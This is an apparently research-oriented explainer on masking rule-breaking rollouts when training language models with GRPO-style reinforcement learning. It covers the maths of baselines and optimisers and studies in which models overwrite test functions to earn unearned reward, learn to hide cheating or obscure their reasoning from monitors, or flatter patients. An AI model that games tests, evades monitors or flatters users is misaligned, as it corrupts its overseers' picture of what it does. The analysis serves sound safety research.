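# Masking rule-breaking rollouts in training: how it works and whether it prevents the behaviour

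## What it means to mask a rollout

Masking is a technique used when training language models on their own output. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rates the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. Some attempts break a rule by cheating on a test, running past a length limit or containing forbidden content. Masking such an attempt means leaving it out of the adjustment, so that it doesn't push the model towards or away from similar attempts.

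In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on coding problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program ran each answer against a set of tests and gave 3.0 points if every test passed, plus 0.5 if the code compiled. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so the model could earn full marks with a function that checked nothing. In some training runs, the researchers flagged answers that looked like cheating and dropped them from the update, which they call screening.

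A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from prompt to final output (some papers call it a trajectory). A *violation* is a rollout that breaks the rule, and the *violation rate* is the share of rollouts that are violations. Overwriting the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. The *detector*, or monitor, flags rollouts. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, or a second language model acting as judge. The *surviving rollouts* are those that remain in the update after masking.

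### From rewards to gradients

Write $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $o$ on prompt $q$, and $r(q,o)$ for the reward. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\, r(q,o) \,\right]$$

Nobody needs to differentiate the scoring program to do this. The gradient of the average reward depends only on the rewards and on the model's own probabilities:

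$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\right]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the direction in weight space that makes output $o$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. In practice the trainer samples a batch of rollouts and averages over them.

The raw formula gives noisy gradient estimates. If rewards are never negative, no sampled rollout is pushed down, and good rollouts become more likely only because they are pushed up more than the rest. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline* $b$, usually an average reward, and call the difference the *advantage*, $A = r - b$. This doesn't change the expected direction of the gradient, because the directions that make each of the model's own samples more likely cancel out on average. But it changes how each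 rollout is pushed, which matters a good deal for masking.

The most common way of getting a baseline for language models is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Rollouts with above-average reward become more likely and those below average less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts it in describing the method. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update for one prompt is roughly

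$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$ and $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length. The full method also clips large steps and adds a *KL term*, a loss that pulls the model back towards a reference model.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) looks like a different activity, since the model learns to reproduce given examples and nobody scores anything. Its objective, over a fixed dataset $D$ of prompts and outputs, is

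$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient, however, has the same form as the one above. *DeepSeekMath* compares the methods and finds that each multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by a coefficient, which is always 1 in SFT and is the advantage plus a correction from the KL term in GRPO.

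Masking replaces $A_i$ with $m_i A_i$, where $m_i$ is 0 if the detector flags rollout $i$ and 1 if not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the mask for over-long answers this way, with $m_i = 1$ only when the answer reached its end marker before the length limit. Applying the same mask to a supervised dataset amounts to deleting the flagged examples before training, which is called *filtering*.

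### Four ways to treat a violation

Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts under the coding rewards above, four solve the problem honestly and four overwrite the tests. These eight earn 3.5 each. The other eight compile but fail, and earn 0.5 each. A trainer who has spotted the four violations can leave their rewards unchanged, give them zero reward, penalise them or mask them. A *penalty* keeps the rollout in training but lowers its reward. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the 3.0 points for correctness, and the table includes all three. Each advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the advantages but does not change their signs.

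| Treatment | Reward of a violation | Group average | Advantage of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as scored | 3.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.625 | +0.375 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| Penalty of 6.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Mask | not used | 2.0 or 1.5 | none (contributes 0) |

A small penalty can leave cheating with an above-average reward, in which case training still reinforces it, but more slowly. A penalty of 3.0 gives a violation the same reward as an honest failure. The mask has two possible averages because the trainer may include the flagged rollouts in the baseline or leave them out. That choice affects the updates from honest rollouts, but the violation itself adds no gradient either way.

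Zero reward is easy to confuse with masking, but a zero is still a score, and its effect depends on what the other rollouts earned. In the table, it is harsher than the middle penalty. Under different scoring, it could reinforce the violation. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for mathematical reasoning, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a group has four right answers, eight wrong ones and four violations scored zero, the average reward is −0.25, so each violation has an advantage of +0.25 and becomes more likely.

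A rollout with zero advantage, by contrast, does not push the policy in either direction. This can happen without a mask. *DAPO* notes that when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt yields no gradient. If all sixteen rollouts had overwritten the tests successfully, GRPO would have neither reinforced nor discouraged the overwriting.

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method from Meta in which judges check each response against a list of constraints. A response that satisfies them all gets a reward between 0 and 1, and one that breaks any of them gets 0. In the first version of the update, the reward multiplies the gradient directly, so a violation adds nothing to the sum, just as if it had been masked. The version they implement subtracts the batch average from each reward first, so a violation's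 reward becomes negative and its term lowers the violation's probability. Over many samples the two versions agree, because the baseline cancels; in the first, violations lose probability because other responses gain it at their expense. Masking after subtracting the baseline differs from both versions, because it removes the violation's term, whatever its sign, and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

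### Why trainers mask

The most direct reason to mask a rollout is that the reward for a violation is wrong. The 3.5 points for overwriting the tests don't measure anything about the code. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences, which can give high scores to incorrect mathematical solutions or to refusals of harmless requests. Discarding such scores seems safer than learning from them.

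That argument supports a penalty at least as well as a mask, though, because masking discards the detector's finding that a rollout cheats. Xu and colleagues built optimisers of both kinds using the same judges. One penalises violations, and another drops them and fine-tunes on the best of what remains. The first did best on mathematics, coding and false refusals, and the second did best on two chat benchmarks and a test of truthfulness, so the results do not settle which is better in general.

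The case for masking is stronger for over-long answers, because the trainer often does not know how good the rollout was. A *truncated response* is one that the system cut off at the length limit, possibly in the middle of sound reasoning. According to *DAPO*, the default of scoring these responses as failures can penalise good reasoning merely for its length, which adds noise to the training signal. *DAPO* first masked the loss of truncated responses, then added a softer penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit. Unlike the mask, which only removes an unreliable score, the penalty trains the model to avoid excess length.

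Some researchers also fear that penalties teach models to conceal cheating. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the detector misses, and training reinforces whichever it finds first. Wong and colleagues cite earlier findings that penalties based on a model's written reasoning can fail to suppress reward hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning instead. Masking does not directly push the model away from the rollouts that the detector catches, so it creates less pressure to evade detection. Some pressure may remain, because a violation that the detector misses still earns its full reward.

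*A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, an online collection, includes a proposal motivated by the same fear. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time according to its monitor. Developers would ask the model to retry each flagged action, train the retry against the monitor, and mask all gradients to the original action. After training, the monitor would still flag about 5% of first attempts, so the developers could still find the misbehaviour. The mask's purpose here is unusual because it is meant to keep the misbehaviour visible. A fall in the violation rate would be a warning sign that the training had spread from the retry to the first attempt.

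### History: rejection sampling and reward-ranked fine-tuning

Training on a selected part of a model's output is older than GRPO. *BRiTE* (2025) traces the idea to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method from 1977 that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting a model to those estimates. One variant estimates the variables by drawing samples and rejecting those that do not fit the data. For language models, the hidden variable is the reasoning between question and answer, and *BRiTE* lists several such methods from 2021 onwards.

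*STaR* (2022) is an early example. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the trainer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and fine-tunes on them, starting from the original model each round. *RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, samples several responses per prompt, keeps the one a reward function ranks highest and fine-tunes the current model on it. *RAFT* suggested that monitoring the filtered dataset could limit reward hacking, because people can inspect the data before the model learns from it.

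In the notation above, rejection sampling is SFT with a coefficient of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. It therefore masks every incorrect answer, and no term in the update lowers a rollout's probability. Current masking removes only the flagged rollouts, and the update still lowers the probability of ordinary failures.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model learns mathematics without the downward push. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, reached an average accuracy of 52.3% over three benchmarks, while GRPO, which also uses wrong answers, reached 56.3%. An improved RAFT, which corrects for samples from a slightly outdated model and clips large steps, reached 56.1%. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly lost variety, its progress slowed after about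 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples help to keep a model exploring. Their experiments concern wrong answers rather than forbidden ones, so they are no evidence that a model will stop cheating without negative examples.

### What "prevent" could mean

Whether masking prevents a behaviour depends on what "prevent" means. In the strongest sense, it means that the model never learns the behaviour, so its tendency to overwrite tests is the same after training as before. A low violation rate does not prove this, because a model can learn a behaviour and rarely show it.

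A more modest claim is that the behaviour stays rare during training. Testing this requires measuring the violation rate among all the rollouts the model produces, including those the mask discards, because the surviving rollouts will contain few violations however many the model commits. The result also depends on the threshold for calling a run reward hacking. Wong and colleagues count a coding run as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers or correct answers have almost collapsed, so a run with 10% exploits and 20% correct answers doesn't count.

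The third sense is that the behaviour stays rare under new conditions, which is what matters to people who use the model. For example, the detector might be gone, or the prompts or length limit might be different. Such a difference between training and later use is called a *distribution shift*. Wong and colleagues include a mild one in their tests by renaming the checking function, with eleven alternatives such as verify_answer, so that they measure the general trick and not a habit of writing one particular name.

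Masking a flagged rollout sets only that rollout's term in the update to zero. The surviving rollouts still change the same weights, so the definition of a mask doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes. For example, *EasyPPO* (2026) points out that dropping truncated responses from all the updates optimises reward among the answers that finish, without directly encouraging the model to finish.

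## Where the mask enters the training step

In each GRPO step, the trainer does the following in order: it samples rollouts, scores them and runs the detector, computes a baseline for each prompt, turns rewards into advantages, averages the loss over the batch, and passes the gradient to an optimiser that changes the weights. The mask is a multiplication by 0 or 1 in the middle of this sequence. Whoever adds it also has to decide how flagged rollouts affect the baseline, the average and the KL term. The optimiser's memory of past gradients also affects the update. Two teams that both mask violations can therefore run quite different updates.

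### Flagging and sorting

Some rules need no judgement, such as the overlong filter in *DAPO*, which masks every truncated response regardless of content. A detector that gives graded scores needs a threshold, which determines how many harmless rollouts the mask removes along with the violations. Wong and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless examples in its validation data. Each of their training steps uses 256 rollouts (16 for each of 16 prompts), so at that rate a batch with no violations would still lose about 13 rollouts.

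Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which Xu and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, uses the judges' verdicts to sort the responses to each prompt into a compliant set and a violating set. Two of its three optimisers learn from the violating set.

The optimiser Calibrated Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) gives violations zero reward. It rewards a compliant response with the estimated probability that the response beats a stored answer to the same prompt. It then subtracts the batch average from these rewards. CRPG also has a convergence proof.

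Constrained Online DPO (CODPO) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses and makes one more likely relative to the other. For each prompt, it pairs the highest-reward compliant response with the lowest-reward violation. This is an odd choice for preventing reward hacking, because a violation that exploits the reward model gets a high reward, and CODPO trains against it only when no other violation for that prompt scores lower.

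The optimiser Calibrated Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) drops violations and fine-tunes on the best remaining response. It also drops responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model, and it weights the chosen response by the same estimated probability that CRPG uses as a reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda wrote in their 2025 post *Steering RL Training* that they knew of no earlier work that screened rollouts to prevent reward hacking. CRRAFT comes close to being an example, but it trains on one good response per prompt and has no group baseline that masking could affect.

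### Before or after the baseline

In GRPO, a flagged rollout can drop out of the loss and still affect every other rollout for the same prompt, because its reward may count towards the baseline. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested both arrangements on truncated responses. Each sets the advantage of a masked rollout to zero. If the trainer masks before computing the baseline, a surviving rollout gets

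$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_{\text{surviving}})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{\text{surviving}})}$$

and if the trainer masks afterwards, both statistics run over all the rewards in the group. *DAPO*'s rule of masking the loss of truncated samples doesn't settle which of these to use.

Wong and colleagues mask flagged rollouts before computing the baseline. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude flagged rollouts from the mean but include them in the standard deviation. The table applies all three rules to the earlier example group, in which four honest solutions and four successful cheats score 3.5 points each and eight failures score 0.5 each.

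| Flagged rollouts count towards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of an honest solution | Advantage of a failure | Sum over the 12 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −4 |
| Standard deviation only | 1.5 | 1.5 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

Ward and colleagues chose their rule to get the zero in the last column. If successful cheats stay in the mean, they raise it, so the update pushes the unmasked rollouts down more than up. Truncated responses usually score as failures, so keeping them in the mean lowers it and gives the unmasked rollouts a net push upwards. The same line of code can therefore change the training objective in opposite directions, depending on how well the violations score.

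### Groups with few survivors

Masking rollouts before computing the baseline works poorly when few rollouts remain. If only one remains, its reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero. If two remain with different rewards, their advantages are +1 and −1 however small the difference, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the difference.

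Masking before the baseline is computed can remove the training signal from problems that the model can't yet solve. Suppose four rollouts overwrite the tests and the other twelve fail. If the trainer masks the four first, every remaining reward is 0.5, all the advantages are zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. If it masks them after computing the baseline, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The model then learns to avoid those particular failures, but the group contains no honest success for it to move towards.

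If the detector flags every rollout in a group, there are none left to average. Ward and colleagues then use the mean over all the rollouts. They need some value because their method still trains on flagged rollouts, but only in a separate set of parameters that they later remove. With an ordinary mask, the value would make no difference. CRRAFT falls back on the stored answer to the prompt if that answer satisfies the judges, and otherwise skips the prompt.

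Wong and colleagues report that heavy screening can sharply increase the number of groups with no usable advantages, which reduces the effective batch size. *Steering RL Training* also describes a single run from their earlier experiments in which the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts. The violations it missed then made up a larger share of the remaining rollouts, and the model learned to cheat. They found no consistent pattern in the responses that explained the increase in flags. In any run, though, removing flagged rollouts raises the share of missed violations among those left. For example, four missed violations are 1.6% of a batch of 256 but 3.1% of the 128 rollouts left when the mask removes half.

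A trainer can refill the batch, as *DAPO* does when all the rewards in a group are equal. Its dynamic sampling procedure draws further prompts until it has enough groups with mixed rewards. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that groups without a gradient shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. With a behavioural mask, the trainer has to test for mixed rewards after removing the flagged rollouts. Otherwise, the group of four cheats and twelve failures passes the test but contributes no gradient once the cheats are removed.

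Refilling takes a lot of extra computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch and discarded many good ones because the batch was already full. It describes an attempt to save the surplus for the next step. Refilling would also change what the model practises, since prompts on which it mostly cheats would tend to be replaced by others.

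### Dividing the loss

GRPO's original loss gives each rollout equal total weight, whatever its length. *HISPO* (2026) contrasts this with *DAPO*'s loss, which sums over all the tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens, so each token has equal weight and longer rollouts count for more. Many papers call this a token-level loss, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the phrase means different things in different papers and libraries.

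With a mask, the trainer must also decide whether the masked tokens still count in the denominator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the overlong filter with only the surviving tokens there:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i m_i\,|o_i|}$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the usual term for token $t$ of rollout $i$. Ward and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts in the whole batch, flagged ones included. He and colleagues divide by all the tokens in the batch, so in their formula a truncated response with zero advantage still adds its full length to the total.

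The difference can be large when the mask removes over-long answers, because these have the most tokens. Suppose a group has twelve finished answers of 2,000 tokens each and four masked answers that hit the limit of 8,000. The unmasked answers total 24,000 tokens and the whole group totals 56,000. Dividing by all the tokens makes the gradient 43% as large as dividing by the unmasked tokens, although the mask removed only a quarter of the rollouts.

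Averaging over only the unmasked rollouts keeps the update at a steady size, but it gives each one more weight, including any violation the detector missed. Dividing by the total number of rollouts, including masked ones, makes the update smaller as the detector flags more. The optimiser can undo much of this reduction, so it may not slow training much when violations spread.

### The KL term on masked rollouts

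Wong and colleagues set the policy-gradient term of a flagged rollout to zero but keep its KL term, so that the total KL loss stays comparable with runs that have no mask. Their masked rollouts therefore still produce a gradient. He and colleagues write out the form of KL loss that GRPO uses. For one token it is

$$D = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities of that token under the reference model and the current one. With a weight of $\beta$ on this loss, its gradient is $\beta(1-u)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If the model has come to favour a token more than the reference model did, $u$ is below 1, and reducing the loss makes the token less likely again.

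The reference model is normally the model before training, and *Steering RL Training* found that Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers at that point. Keeping the KL term on a masked cheat therefore tends to discourage the cheat, but only weakly. Wong and colleagues use $\beta = 0.001$, so for a token that has become more likely, the KL term in this form has less than a thousandth of the effect of an advantage of 1. That could matter over hundreds of steps, but it is too weak to replace a penalty.

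He and colleagues warn that when rollouts have zero advantage but still feed the KL loss, or an entropy loss that rewards varied output, those losses gain weight relative to the policy gradient and may make training unstable. They therefore drop every group whose advantages are all zero, and their final recipe has no KL loss. The KL term also confounds a test of masking, because it slightly discourages cheating independently of the mask.

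### What Adam does with a missing gradient

Most of these trainers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which don't apply the gradient directly. As *SkillAdam* (2026) sets out, Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then moves the weight by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

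where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. (In these formulas $m_t$ is the average gradient, often called momentum, and not the mask.)

The momentum carries old gradients forward in a running average. Wong and colleagues use $\beta_1 = 0.9$, so each gradient enters the average with a weight of 0.1, which then shrinks by 10% per step. If a batch of undetected violations pushes the weights towards cheating, the earlier gradients keep pushing them that way even if the detector catches every violation in the next step. *ANCORA* (2026) describes this drift for steps in which every advantage is zero and puts its duration at about ten steps, although about 35% of the momentum remains at that point. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) argues that momentum may do more harm than good in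 reinforcement learning generally, because the data change as the model changes, while the average retains gradients from earlier versions of the model.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ largely cancels a lasting change in gradient size. If every gradient halves and stays at that size, $m_t$ halves, $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ eventually halves too, and the step returns to its old size. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the value Wong and colleagues use, this takes on the order of a hundred steps. A constant factor in the denominator of the loss therefore matters much less than it first appears. A sudden rise in the number of masked rollouts shrinks the updates for a time, but Adam later restores roughly the old step size, with a direction computed from fewer rollouts.

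Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which can undermine a mask that misses a few violations. Suppose cheating rollouts produce a steady gradient of 1.01 on some weight, with 1.00 coming from rollouts the detector catches and 0.01 from those it misses. The mask cuts the gradient to 0.01. Once Adam's running averages settle, it divides 0.01 by 0.01 and moves the weight as fast as it would have without a mask. Real gradients are noisy and honest rollouts also affect the same weights, so the effect will rarely be this extreme.

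Ward and colleagues changed the optimiser to prevent such cancellation. They compute $m_t$ from the masked gradient but $v_t$ from the gradient without the mask. In the example, Adam would then divide 0.01 by 1.01, and the weight would move at about a hundredth of the speed.

### Masking single tokens

A trainer could also mask only the offending part of a rollout, such as the lines that redefine run_tests(). This is risky with GRPO because every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so the remaining lines would still get credit for the reward that the cheat earned. The model might then learn to write whatever usually comes before an overwritten test. Masking the whole rollout avoids this but also excludes any good code in it from training.

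A more established use of token masks is to correct for stale or inexact samples. The program that generates rollouts is usually separate from the one that computes gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently and the generating copy of the model may be a few updates behind. Trainers compensate by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. When the probabilities differ too much, this correction becomes unreliable, so some methods mask the token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that masks tokens based on the drift accumulated over the response so far, with stricter limits near the start because an early deviation affects everything that follows.

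### Trust Region Masking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that token masks don't solve the problem of mismatched copies. Removing a token from the loss leaves the two copies as far apart as before, and the guarantee that an update improves the model depends on their largest disagreement at any token. Their method therefore masks the whole rollout:

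$$M_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \max_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c_{i,t}) \le \delta, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c_{i,t})$ measures how much the two copies' predictions differ at token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\delta$ is the limit. The trainer can apply this rule only after running the current model over the rollout, whereas a behavioural detector can often run as soon as sampling ends. The trainer computes the advantage first, then multiplies it by the mask, and divides the sum by the full batch size.

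Li and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their worked example, with responses of 4,096 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound on the error of an update is 1,677. Their bound is 4.1, about 400 times tighter but still larger than the reward's full range. In experiments training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, a limit of $\delta = 0.05$ kept the two copies close and training stable. A looser limit of 0.1 failed on its own, as did a limit of 0.002 on the average disagreement, but the two worked together.

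The rule here concerns the two copies of the model, not the content of the answer, so a correct and honest rollout can break it. Long rollouts are more likely to break it because they contain more tokens that might exceed the limit. The mask therefore affects long reasoning most.

Li and colleagues also concede that the mask doesn't create the guarantee, which holds only if the copies agree closely enough everywhere, and then the mask removes nothing. When they don't agree closely enough, the mask keeps the most erratic gradients out of the update and serves as a warning. They recommend checking that more than 70% of rollouts pass. A trainer who masks cheating could track this pass rate to see how much of the batch remains and how often the detector flags the behaviour.

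### What developers have documented

At the start of training for one of Skywork AI's Skywork-OR1 reasoning models, about 40% of responses hit the 8,000-token limit, and He and colleagues tried masks to keep those responses from distorting the training signal. They left the masks out of the final pipeline because they found that scoring truncated responses as failures saved tokens without holding back later progress.

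In their work on CGPO, Meta researchers built a method that discards rule-breaking rollouts and tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, mainly with open-source data. These tests don't establish that Meta used the method for a released model.

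## What objective masking optimises

Without a mask, the expected policy gradient is the gradient of the average reward. A mask removes some of its terms, and the remaining terms generally point in a different direction. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that switch between roles, argues this for token masks. It shows that the masked and full updates agree on average only if the removed tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage, so the masked update isn't simply a less noisy version of the full one. Cheating rollouts are far from meeting this condition, because trainers mask them for their unearned rewards. Masking therefore changes the training objective, and when whole rollouts are masked, the new objective can be calculated.

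### Two ways to raise the average reward

Take a single prompt and a detector that makes no mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout follows the rule, so the violation rate is $1-p$. Let $\bar r$ be the mean reward of the rollouts that follow the rule and $r_v$ the mean reward of those that break it. The average reward is then

$$J = p\,\bar r + (1-p)\,r_v$$

He and colleagues derive the special case in which truncated responses score zero, so that $J = p\,\bar r$. They point out that a model can then raise its score by finishing more often or by answering better when it finishes. Early in their training run, most of the gain came from finishing more often. The gradients below build on that decomposition, but they were derived for this report and are not results from the Skywork report.

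If violations get zero reward, the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \bar r\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla \bar r$$

The first term makes violations rarer, and the second raises the average reward of rollouts that follow the rule, regardless of how many there are. If violations get a reward of $-c$ instead, the average reward is $p\,\bar r - (1-p)\,c$ and the gradient is $(\bar r + c)\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r$, so the penalty directly strengthens the term that makes violations rarer.

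For a mask, it is easier to start from the update itself. Each surviving rollout contributes $(r-b)\nabla\log\pi(o)$, where $b$ is the baseline, and a violation contributes nothing. Write $V$ for the set of violations. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the expected update is

$$\sum_{o \notin V} \pi(o)\,(r(o)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(o) = \sum_{o\notin V} (r(o)-b)\,\nabla\pi(o) = \nabla(p\,\bar r) - b\,\nabla p$$

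which equals $(\bar r - b)\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r$. In ordinary training the baseline cancels, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1. Those of the surviving rollouts add up to $p$, which can change, so the choice of baseline now matters.

If the trainer masks before computing the baseline, then $b = \bar r$ and the $\nabla p$ term disappears. Masking afterwards gives $b = p\,\bar r + (1-p)\,r_v$, which leaves a coefficient of $(1-p)(\bar r - r_v)$ on $\nabla p$.

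| Treatment of violations | Expected gradient | Direct push on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as scored | $(\bar r - r_v)\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r + (1-p)\nabla r_v$ | Up if violations score above $\bar r$, down if below |
| Zero reward | $\bar r\,\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r$ | Down if $\bar r$ is positive |
| Reward of $-c$ | $(\bar r + c)\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r$ | Down if $\bar r + c$ is positive |
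| Mask before the baseline | $p\nabla\bar r$ | None |
| Mask after the baseline | $(1-p)(\bar r - r_v)\nabla p + p\nabla\bar r$ | Up if violations score above $\bar r$, down if below |

The gradients in the table are for a trainer that uses large groups, divides by the total number of rollouts, and does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. Smaller groups change them only slightly. With $G$ rollouts per group, if masking happens after the baseline is computed, the gradient is $(G-1)/G$ times the tabulated one, or 15/16 for the usual group of sixteen, because each rollout's own reward is part of the average.

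When the trainer masks before the baseline, the $\nabla p$ term is missing at any group size. For a rollout that follows the rule,

$$\nabla\log\pi(o) = \nabla\log p + \nabla\log\hat\pi(o)$$

where $\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o)/p$ is its probability given that no violation occurs. All the survivors share the component $\nabla\log p$. The update multiplies it by the sum of their advantages, which is zero when the baseline is their own average. Dividing every advantage by the same standard deviation leaves the sum at zero, so this conclusion also holds for full GRPO.

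GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards does change the balance between prompts. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) find that with rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the probability of a correct answer, while the plain policy gradient maximises $s$ itself. By the same calculation, masking before the baseline in GRPO replaces $p\nabla\bar r$ with $p\nabla(2\arcsin\sqrt{\bar r})$. For one prompt, this changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Over many prompts, it gives more weight to those where $\bar r$ is close to 0 or 1.

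### When the violation rate drops out

For a single prompt, masking before computing the baseline trains the model to increase $\bar r$, the average reward among unmasked rollouts. Wong and colleagues mask this way, so their screening runs optimise $\bar r$, apart from a small KL term. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A model that never cheats and solves the problem in 60% of its rollouts has $\bar r = 0.6$. A model that cheats in 99% of its rollouts and solves the problem in the remaining 1% scores higher, with $\bar r = 1$.

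A model can even raise $\bar r$ without solving more problems. Say it gives a correct solution 30% of the time, fails honestly 50% of the time and cheats 20% of the time, so that $\bar r = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. If it cheated whenever it would have failed honestly, it would still solve the problem 30% of the time, but $\bar r$ would be 1. Giving cheats zero reward removes the benefit of this change but doesn't prevent it, since a cheat and an honest failure then earn the same and $J$ stays at 0.3. Of the treatments in the table, only a negative reward reliably ranks a cheat below an honest failure.

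*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, by the blogger kalomaze, makes the same objection to masking over-long answers. Nobody applies a mask when people use the model, kalomaze argues, so the trainer is improving only a selected part of the output distribution, while users see all of it. Masking is "the absence of pressure", so it does not train the model to avoid whatever gets masked. The gradient $p\nabla\bar r$ supports this when masking happens before the baseline is computed.

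But according to kalomaze, *DAPO* computes the advantages first and masks afterwards, which leaves some pressure against truncation. A truncated response normally scores as a failure, so $\bar r$ is above $r_v$ and the update makes truncation less likely. This pressure is $1-p$ times as strong as it would be without a mask, so the mask leaves 40% of the original pressure when 40% of responses hit the limit, and 2% when 2% do. kalomaze calls the combined effect of this baseline and the mask essentially uninterpretable. That seems too pessimistic, because the effect's expected direction follows from three averages that a trainer can log.

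For reward hacking, the sign is usually reversed. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, overwriting the tests earns the maximum reward, so honest rollouts can at best match it. Masking after the baseline so never pushes directly against the cheat, and it pushes towards the cheat whenever some honest rollouts fail. As cheating spreads, this push gets closer to its unmasked strength, rising from 5% of it when one rollout in twenty cheats to 60% when twelve in twenty do.

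In their medical chat task, masking could push the model towards or away from flattery, depending on how hard the question is. The model answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, and it earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. If a trainer flagged only the answers that agreed with a wrong patient and masked them after computing the baseline, the update would push towards flattery on questions where the other answers earned less than 0.5 on average, and away from it on easier questions.

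### A worked example

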